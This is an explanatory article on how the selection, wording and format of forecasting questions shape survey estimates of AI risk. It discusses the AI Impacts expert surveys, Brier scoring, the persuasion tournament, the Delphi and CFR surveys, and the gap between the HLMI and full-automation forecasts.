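# How the choice of forecasting questions shapes conclusions about AI risk

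## Forecasting questions and the main surveys of AI risk

A forecasting question is about a stated future event and has a deadline, an answer format and, usually, a written rule for deciding afterwards what happened. Researchers put such questions to experts, practised forecasters and the public to get numerical estimates of things that nobody can measure yet. A prominent example is the danger from artificial intelligence (AI). In one widely cited result, AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%.

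In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran a survey that asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5%.

The 5% figure reflects several choices that the survey's designers could have made differently. The survey asked for the probability of extinction-level harm, but for misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control it asked how much concern each deserved, so it gives no comparable percentages for those risks. The extinction-level question covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone. Respondents typed in a number, whereas other researchers have offered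 ranges to choose from. The question had no resolution criteria (the written rule by which someone later settles a question as yes, no or a number), so it did not define how bad an outcome must be to count as "severe". It also had no deadline, although another group of respondents received a version with a 100-year limit. It set no condition, whereas a companion question told everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. The result also depends on the summary statistic. The mean of the same 1,321 answers was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

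Many of the figures in public debate are even less clearly defined. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe: around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner also includes a chart from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which gives a 21.5% likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. This survey asked about a different event from the one behind the 5%, so comparing the two figures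 could wrongly suggest that the risk over five years is four times the risk over all time.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. It takes many outcomes to test a forecaster's probabilities, because one outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was right or wrong. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they put at 70% will happen.

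The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write f for the forecast and o for the outcome, with o equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared gap between the two, averaged over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if the event failed to happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own version adds the squared error on the "no" side as well, which doubles these values for a yes-or-no question.)

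The score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f. Their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when f equals p, so exaggerating or being overly cautious makes the expected score worse.

Scoring rules fail to encourage honest forecasts of human extinction. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to compute the scores, so forecasts can be scored only if extinction does not happen. The score is then f², where f is the forecast probability and lower scores are better. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore report 0% whatever they believed.

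Disempowerment might leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but they could never confirm that it was permanent. A question without a deadline, such as the one behind the 5%, can never resolve as "no". If the deadline is 2100, most of the people who answer the question will die before then.

Even someone who waited until the deadline to score the forecasts would learn very little from a single event. If one forecaster gave extinction a 5% chance, another gave it 1%, and humanity survived, their scores would be 0.0025 and 0.0001. If 1% was the right figure, they would need about a hundred separate, comparable events before the gap between their average scores reached twice its standard error. If 5% was right, they would need nearly five hundred. Forecasters can collect that many events for rain or elections, but not for human extinction.

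In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran one of the main studies in this field, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the numbers could be too high or too low. Karger still thinks they are worth collecting, because people who argue about policy already rely on unstated forecasts and can see where they differ once the numbers are published. Karger's model for this is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose organisers have tracked expectations about inflation and growth since the 1960s. The comparison seems fair for tracking opinion but is weaker as a guide to accuracy, since inflation forecasters regularly find out how wrong they were.

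Organisers have tried two ways to deal with the difficulty of scoring long-range forecasts. One is to score people on near-term questions and hope that their skill carries over to distant ones. The other is to reward metapredictions, which are forecasts of what other people will say. The theory is that a forecaster who expects a careful group to reach the truth will do best by looking for the truth too.

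### Four sources of AI risk forecasts

AI Impacts and collaborators ran the **Expert Survey on Progress in AI** in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2022 round drew 738 respondents from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 the team widened the pool to five conferences and a journal, found 20,066 email addresses, and received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the 18,459 addresses that worked. The team offered each respondent $50 after a pilot in which the paid group answered at a much higher rate, and the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Most respondents saw only some of the questions, because the team assigned many at random to keep the survey short. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round as a rerun with nearly identical questions,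 which allows comparisons between years. In AI Impacts' undated *FAQ* on the method, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists the 2024 results as still to come.

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had top accuracy records in earlier, mostly geopolitical tournaments, and 89 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. They worked through 59 questions in four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally revised their forecasts after reading another team's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons, and on the long-run questions it scored participants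 on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. It asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, which it defined as an event that kills a tenth or more of humanity in the space of five years.

**The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).** The same institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to continue it through 2028. Each month it sends new questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. Panel members explain their forecasts in writing. Because the panel stays largely the same, researchers can track how opinion changes. They can also check the near-term forecasts as they fall due. The first three monthly waves covered general AI progress, AI in science, and adoption across society. The institute does most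 of its work on catastrophic risk in separate projects.

**Metaculus** is a public forecasting website that opened in 2015. Anyone with an account can make a forecast and revise it until the question closes. Staff and users write the questions and their resolution criteria. The site publishes a combined forecast for each question and scores the forecasters once the answer is known. Users choose whether to take part and which questions to answer, so different questions may attract different groups of forecasters. Researchers still use the site's forecasts. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI alongside its own results.

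These sources also differ in how much thought they require. Respondents spend about 15 minutes in total on the AI Impacts survey, while participants in the tournament had months to argue.

### Question effects and respondent effects

Two surveys can report different numbers because their questions or their respondents differ. A question effect is a change in the answers caused by the choice of question, such as its topic, wording, format or deadline. A respondent effect is a change caused by who answers. Headlines about "what experts think" tend to conflate the two, and sometimes the data are insufficient to separate them.

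In a small survey at Harvard University, the organisers of a public event on AI risk asked their audience an adapted version of the question that had produced the 5% median in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) offers several explanations for the difference: the audience was self-selected and came from a different population, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis and asked people to choose a range instead of giving a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The audience is probably the main cause, since three versions of the question within the 2023 survey produced medians of only 5% or 10%. But the organisers gave everyone the same version, so their data can't show how much of the difference came from the audience and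 how much from the question.

A wording experiment, also known as a split-ballot experiment, can isolate the effect of how a question is put. Researchers give different versions of a question to random subsets of the same respondents. The groups should therefore resemble one another in expertise, age and temperament, so a gap in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the question. Survey researchers call this a framing effect. Grace and colleagues built several such comparisons into their survey, which is one reason it matters so much to the study of question choice.

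Who answers a survey also affects its results, though people disagree about the direction of the bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists respondent effects separately from framing effects and warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The more common complaint about the 5% figure is that worried researchers were more eager to answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, gives this complaint some support. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so if people who know the safety literature answer more often, they could raise the result.

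AI Impacts tested this on the 2023 data. Only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. When Grace looked only at respondents who had thought about the matter "a little" or "very little", the median was still 5%. Those who had thought about it more gave somewhat higher numbers, which fits the other survey's finding, but there were too few of them to shift the overall median. Some of the imbalance ran the other way, because researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

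This is good evidence against the idea that alarmed researchers flooded the survey. However, it comes from the survey's own lead, and it can't show how the 85% who never responded would have answered. Some of them may have ignored the survey because they thought it was pointless, and a check on the people who did respond can't detect that. Nonresponse is less of a problem for the wording experiments. Respondents were randomly assigned to different versions of a question, so if the sample leans towards worry or optimism, it leans the same way in every group. A difference between the groups' answers therefore still shows how the wording affected the people who responded.

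This section covers how the choice of question affects survey results. It discusses the effects of who responded only where a reader comparing surveys would otherwise attribute them to the questions.

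## Which questions get asked and which are left out

A wording experiment compares versions of a question that the organisers have already decided to ask. By then they have left out most of the questions they could have asked about AI, and they seldom publish a list of the ones they dropped.

A possible harm gets into a survey only if someone on the team thinks of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes forecasting of advanced AI as reliant on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommends bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to find the blind spots. The harm must also be measurable. Researchers can count deaths, dollars and benchmark scores, but would struggle to count a gradual loss of trust in the courts. If they want to score the forecasts, the outcome must be known within a few years. The question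 also has to interest the sponsor. A foreign policy institute will ask about treaties and rival powers, while a safety group will ask about loss of control. Finally, the question has to fit in a survey that respondents may spend only 10 or 15 minutes on.

These filters shift estimates of risk in different directions. Requiring questions to resolve quickly excludes those about extinction, the most alarming outcome, but a sponsor worried about extinction will add them back. Requiring measurable outcomes excludes both diffuse social harms and diffuse benefits.

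### Rigour against relevance

Choosing questions about measurable events that will settle soon can mean leaving out the questions that matter most. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls this the trade-off between rigour and relevance. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" is plainly relevant, but nobody can settle it in time to learn from the answer. A question such as "Will an AI system pass a certain coding test by next December?" will have a clear answer, though its bearing on extinction is open to argument. Critics dismissed the early forecasting tournaments as trivial pursuits because of similar doubts about relevance. The questions in AI Digest's yearly survey, which cover benchmark scores and company revenue, are near the rigorous end.

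Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio with some questions of each kind. For the rigorous part, they want clusters of early-warning signs that each correlate strongly with the distant outcome but only weakly with one another, so that each sign adds new information. They illustrate this with a scenario in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040, for which experts in 2015 nominated three early signs.

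A useful sign must also have a reasonable chance of appearing. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but the paper gives it a probability of less than 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but would hardly change the estimates. The best questions are about events between these two extremes.

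Nobody can calculate how well an early sign correlates with a catastrophe that has never happened. Experts have to pick the signs by intuition, and Karger and colleagues admit to having "no objective method" of ensuring that they pick well. To address this, they propose having skilled forecasters judge which questions are most informative and predict one another's judgments. This would show whether the forecasters agree, but Karger and colleagues concede that, with such methods in general, people can agree because they share a mistake. A portfolio of questions can also miss a harm entirely if it is too slow to produce early signs and too obscure for anyone to have included it among the long-range questions.

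### How omissions change an average

Suppose someone could list every relevant question about AI risk and obtain an answer to each on a common scale. Call the answer a. Let r equal 1 for a question that the organisers ask and 0 for one that they leave out, and let f be the share of questions they ask. Then:

Average of a over asked questions − average of a over all relevant questions = Cov(r, a) / f

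Cov(r, a) is the covariance of r and a across the full list. It is positive if the organisers tend to ask questions with high answers, and negative if they tend to ask questions with low answers.

The proof starts from the covariance, which by definition equals the average of r × a minus f times the average of a. Because r is 0 for every omitted question, the average of r × a is f times the average of a over the asked questions. Dividing the covariance by f leaves the average of a over the asked questions minus its average over all questions. Survey statisticians use the same algebra for people who do and don't respond.

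In an invented example, a panel of experts answers ten questions, each about whether something will happen by 2036. Two teams each have room for four of the questions. One picks events it can check against public records, while the other's sponsor cares about extreme or neglected harms.

| Invented question | Panel's answer | First team asks | Second team asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud costs $10 billion in one year | 30% | Yes | No |
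| A court finds that an AI hiring tool wronged 10,000 applicants | 26% | Yes | No |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack cuts power to a million homes | 24% | Yes | No |
| Driverless vehicles kill 1,000 people in one year | 20% | Yes | No |
| Most people stop believing genuine video evidence | 20% | No | No |
| Heavy chatbot use makes a generation lonelier | 16% | No | No |
| Governments lose the power to restrain AI companies | 14% | No | Yes |
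| AI helps someone release a pathogen that kills a million people | 10% | No | Yes |
| An AI system permanently escapes human control | 6% | No | Yes |
| AI systems suffer on a large scale | 4% | No | Yes |

The average of all ten answers is 17%. The first team's four questions average 25%, which is 8 points too high. The identity gives the same result. Adding up the four answers and dividing by ten gives an average r × a of 10. Subtracting f times the overall average, 0.4 × 17 = 6.8, leaves a covariance of 3.2, and dividing that by f gives 3.2 / 0.4 = 8.

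The second team's questions average 8.5%, which is 8.5 points too low. The covariance is 3.4 − 6.8 = −3.4, and dividing it by 0.4 gives −8.5. The panel's opinions are the same for both teams, but the first team's average is the highest that any four questions could produce and the second team's is the lowest.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the scale measures. If the panel had rated how bad each event would be, the second team's average would probably have been too high, because its list includes a million deaths and a permanent loss of control. The same four questions could therefore make harm from AI look less likely but more severe.

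The right-hand side also equals ρ × σ × √((1 − f)/f), where ρ is the correlation between r and a, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the full list. The number of respondents doesn't appear in this expression, so recruiting a larger panel doesn't reduce the bias. When organisers ask only a small share of the relevant questions, even a weak correlation produces a large bias. If they ask one in fifty, the square root equals 7, and a correlation of 0.1 shifts the average by 0.7 standard deviations. Choosing questions at random from the full list would make the expected bias zero.

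Nobody has the full list, though. One of the longest available is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and was the basis for the survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out any risk that wasn't in those frameworks, and its length depends on how finely they divided the risks. Splitting cyberattacks into twenty separate risks would change the average over "all relevant questions" without changing the danger. Besides, the questions that nobody asked have no answers to put into the formula, so analysts can rarely measure the covariance, although they can reason about its likely sign from what they know of the filters. A coverage audit, which compares a question set with an outside list of topics, can find gaps but can't show how people would have answered the missing questions.

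### Agenda-setting experiments

The identity assumes that people's answers don't depend on what else the organisers ask. Research on agenda-setting suggests that the choice of topics may also change what people think. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters to name the key issues and compared their answers with coverage in the news media serving the town. Across five main issues, the correlation between coverage and voters' concern was 0.97. However, five issues are very few, and a correlation at one point in time can't show whether the coverage shaped voters' concerns or responded to them.

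In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) tested for causation by removing some stories from television newscasts and inserting others from an archive. They recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, through classified advertisements, paid them $20 each, and told them the study was about how the public evaluates news programmes. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the first day, watched what they believed was the previous evening's newscast on each of the next four days, and filled in a second questionnaire on the sixth.

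In the first experiment, 13 people saw a total of 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Those who saw the stories ranked defence sixth among eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards, while its rank in the other group hardly changed. In the second experiment, which had 44 participants, defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw stories about it, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw stories about pollution. Stories about inflation had no detectable effect. The researchers attributed this to participants already rating inflation's importance at an average of 18.5 out of a possible 20.

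The groups were small, the researchers randomised whole viewing sessions instead of individuals, and they gave the final questionnaire only a day after the last broadcast. The experiments are decent evidence that selecting topics can change people's priorities, but they provide little evidence about how large the change is in ordinary life or how long it lasts.

Iyengar and colleagues also tested whether coverage changed the standards by which viewers judged the president, an effect they call priming. In the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. Results from the first experiment were less consistent.

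Viewers who mentally argued with the stories changed their priorities less, and those who knew most about politics argued the most. AI experts might resist in the same way, at least within their specialism. Forecasting in a tournament also differs from ranking national problems, and reading a question about biological weapons needn't make an attack seem more likely. Priming looks like the more realistic worry, because someone who has just answered ten questions about cyberattacks may think mainly of cyberattacks when estimating overall AI risk. This is conjecture, since the newscast experiments did not involve forecasts.

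The people who read the results are probably the closest parallel to the television audience. Most know less than the respondents and can't see which questions the organisers left out. A chart of expert estimates for a dozen dangers gives them a list of things to worry about even before they read the estimates.

Setting the agenda can also change a group's decision without changing anyone's mind. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe how they became interested in this when their large flying club had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the club was to choose among these by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances they could not yet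 define, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda.

A committee of three shows how this can happen. Suppose the first member prefers A to B to C, the second prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A chair who wants A can hold the vote between B and C first, and then put the winner, B, against A. A chair who wants C can start with A against B, and then put the winner, A, against C. The members vote according to their real preferences whichever order the chair picks.

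An agenda setter can get their way even when members look ahead and vote tactically. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analysed a model with such voters, in which the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals. The setter still gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy was in force at the start, provided that preferences meet a condition called manipulability, which holds when there is a rich range of possible policies.

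Honest answers from the same people can support different conclusions, depending on which questions they are asked. This is true of forecasting surveys as well as committees, although survey organisers have no sequence of votes to exploit. A probability for one event does not eliminate another event from consideration.

### Open questions and closed lists

Survey organisers influence topics most when they ask people to choose from a list. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) tested this in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* with a question about the most important problem facing the United States. One random group answered in their own words. Another received a list of four problems that people seldom mention unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The second group were told they could name a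 different problem instead. About 2% of the first group named one of the four problems, compared with 60% of the second.

Inviting respondents to name something else did little to reduce the list's influence on their answers. They seem to have taken the four options as a guide to the sort of answer the researchers wanted, or found it easier to choose one than to think of their own.

Open questions also filter answers, because people write down whatever comes to mind, and recent news comes to mind easily. Analysts must then sort the free text into categories, which brings back the researchers' list. AI experts can presumably recall more risks unaided than the public can recall national problems, so the gap between formats may be smaller for them. But the formats can produce different answers even when respondents know about an issue, as most Americans in 1987 surely knew about public schools.

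### The Delphi study and its 24 risks

The 21.5% figure for dangerous AI capabilities comes from a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the repository's scheme for sorting its 1,725 risks into 24 categories, which range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI misalignment.

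For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights. If organisations took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. With "pragmatic" measures, they still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

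The broad list is a strength. Unlike AI Impacts, Saeri and colleagues asked experts the same severity question about every risk, so they could compare power centralisation (18.0%) with false or misleading information (12.8%). A survey about extinction alone could not have shown that experts take either risk so seriously.

However, the categories are very wide. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone criminals using off-the-shelf tools, so its 21.0% doesn't show which of them worried the experts. Saeri and colleagues decided against narrower categories because respondents already had to rate each risk under two scenarios and then judge which people, organisations and sectors were vulnerable or responsible. They also warn that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster crossing the catastrophic threshold than a gradual social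 change, which would bias the ratings towards security risks.

Including a topic in a survey may not be enough to learn what experts think about it. One item asked about AI welfare, the risk of harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none allowed for an AI system or an animal as the victim. The researchers told experts to rate AI welfare in the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing rather than a judgment of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their charts and cautioned readers not to take its low ratings as a sign that experts think it unimportant.

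The same panel also ranked the risks differently when asked two questions. Besides rating severity, each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them.

| Rank | By expected severity | By share choosing it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics | Power centralisation (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
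| 4 | Power centralisation | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
| 5 | False information | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The first three severity scores are equal to two decimal places. Only three risks are in both columns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference arises because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but chose their top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may also have worried about things the severity scale didn't capture. Someone who reported only one of these rankings would describe the panel's fears differently depending on which one they chose.

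The experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the 24 catastrophes would happen. Readers can't calculate it from the separate percentages for each catastrophe, because the risks overlap and probably rise and fall together.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran a survey between April and June 2026 that asked almost entirely different questions. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes. Of those who gave a location, 84% were based in North America. More respondents rated themselves highly on knowledge of international relations (73%) than on technical developments in AI (39%).

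CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* covers how many countries or companies will be able to build the most advanced AI by 2035, whether governments will agree on common rules, who will set standards, and whether military AI makes war between great powers more likely. It has no questions about extinction or the probability of mass deaths, so its results can't show whether foreign policy experts think extinction is unlikely or whether they worry about it.

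Most of the questions offer closed lists, which matters for how CFR reported the answers. Brandt and Segal list job displacement, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture by AI firms as "top concerns". These come from a question about where institutions' failure to keep up with AI is most likely to cause social or political instability. Its four named answers were these three and courts unable to deal with AI-related harms. Respondents could write in something else, but Schuman and Scott's result gives little reason to expect that many would. The finding is informative about the order of the four options CFR picked, but it is weak evidence of what these experts would have named as their chief concerns unprompted.

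Another question was about how poorer countries might find new routes to development, if such routes emerge. Respondents had to choose one of four mechanisms and could not add their own. According to CFR's summary of the results, 64% think meaningful benefits would require a fundamental shift in how companies build AI, away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. The closest option was that AI becomes a general-purpose technology "accessible at low cost". A respondent who expected today's models to get cheaper could have picked that option.

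According to the same summary, more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. In the questionnaire, respondents rated how far each of seven possible events would shift their expectations if it happened within three years. The events included an accident, a treaty, and a war or acute crisis between the United States and China. Respondents did not say which event was most likely or choose one trigger over the others. Their answers support a more modest claim, that most of them think an accident would bring governments closer together on AI rules.

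CFR's questions provide information on its own subject that the Delphi study can't. Saeri and colleagues treated the centralisation of power as a harm and asked how severe it would be, whereas CFR asked whether it would happen. CFR's respondents split 46% to 54% between expecting a few builders of advanced AI and expecting many. Some of CFR's questions also allowed for positive outcomes, such as AI making relations between the United States and China more stable.

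The main sources of AI risk forecasts differ just as much in what they can show.

| Question set | What its answers can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from many kinds of risk | Extinction as distinct from lesser catastrophes; harm after 2030; harm to AI systems and animals |
| CFR survey | Expected effects on power, rules and stability among states by 2035 | Extinction; probability of mass deaths |
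| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment; level of concern about several other harms | Comparable probabilities for misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Probability of extinction, and of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | How likely AI is to do lasting political damage without mass deaths, since both headline measures count deaths |
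| LEAP, first three waves | Expected pace of AI progress, use in science and adoption | Most catastrophic risks |

A gap in one of these question sets can make experts look calmer or more alarmed than they are. The CFR questionnaire has no place to record a forecast that AI will wipe out humanity before 2035, except perhaps in an optional comment. The Delphi study has the opposite gap. Its severity scale starts at negligible harm, so an expert who thought that AI would save far more lives than it took could not record the lives saved.

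## How the wording of the event changes the answer

Two descriptions of an event that look almost interchangeable can produce very different forecasts. A striking example is a pair of survey questions about when machines will be able to do all the work that people do.

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. The first group forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. The second group forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), "when all occupations are fully automatable" by the same standard. Both definitions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

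When combined, the 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, while the 774 answers about occupations gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The two earlier rounds of the survey had produced similar gaps.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
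| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 4 years of 2023, and FAOL a 10% chance within 14 years. For a 50% chance, the figures were 24 and 93 years. The gap in years is much smaller at 10% than at 50%, but at both levels the occupations question made the event seem between three and four times as distant.

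The wording also affects how opinion appears to change over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later, so the HLMI answers suggested that opinion was stable and the FAOL answers suggested that researchers had become more sceptical. Between 2022 and 2023, both dates moved earlier, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. The FAOL results are noisier, since only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

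### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the difference. They list several possible causes, and other answers in the same survey give some idea of how much of the difference each could explain.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who expected a war or a collapse in research funding had to ignore it when forecasting HLMI but could allow for it when forecasting FAOL. This could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought disruption very likely. The FAOL forecast rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, so it may have been near 20% in 2047, when the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. If d is the chance of a disruption that prevents full automation by 2047, explaining the whole gap requires (1 − d) × 50% to be no more than 20%, so d must be at least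 60%. It's hard to believe that AI researchers on average expected science to suffer that badly within 24 years.

The two groups also answered different questions before the main one. The FAOL group first estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen, so they had a difficult case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI group instead considered a few tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry, writing a school history essay and playing Angry Birds.

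The survey's other results fit this explanation. Respondents placed surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, although a machine that can do "every task" should be able to do both jobs. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years to do every task. Different people answered many of these questions, and solving a famous open problem arguably isn't a task that human workers can do on demand. Still, the pattern suggests that people who read "every task" imagined fairly ordinary tasks, while people who had just named the last job to be automated were thinking about that job.

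Respondents may also have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as mainly mental. If so, they should have expected physical jobs to last longest. But the late occupations they named were most often in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). They also expected AI researchers to become automatable later than surgeons. Doubts about robots may have pushed the FAOL date somewhat later, but they don't seem to be the main cause.

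Finally, respondents may have overlooked the instruction about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers, and they may have forecast when that would happen, even though the question asked only when it would be possible. Specialists do make this mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", contrary to the wording of the question. But respondents thought truck driving would become fully automatable in only about 12 years, and that date should have been much later if they were adding decades for adoption to every occupation. They could have added more time for some jobs than for others, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

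The order of the questions seems the most convincing of the four explanations, though the misreading about adoption may also have contributed. The survey can't confirm this, because the two questions differed in their definitions, names, assumptions and preceding questions. Random assignment makes it likely that these differences together caused the gap, but it can't show how much each one contributed. To separate their effects, organisers would have to vary them independently. Testing three features with two versions each would require eight groups, and the 2,488 people who answered in 2023 would have provided about 311 for each. Asking some people both questions would also show whether individuals hold such inconsistent views or whether the inconsistency appears only between groups.

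The same survey included a cleaner comparison. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave all of them the same definition and four examples of such research. Half also saw a fifth example, about reducing bias in AI models. Adding it had no detectable effect (p = 0.564), although it might have been expected to influence people who think of safety as a matter of fairness. Changes in wording don't always matter, and people can't reliably guess which ones will.

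Two other results from the survey suggest that respondents' views were closer to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues asked how far AI had come towards human-level performance in each respondent's own area, and over how many years. Extending those rates in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This method is crude, since AI could reach human level in most areas without reaching it in all of them. The FAOL date also depends heavily on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities only for dates up to 50 years ahead, so any later dates for them came from a fitted curve.

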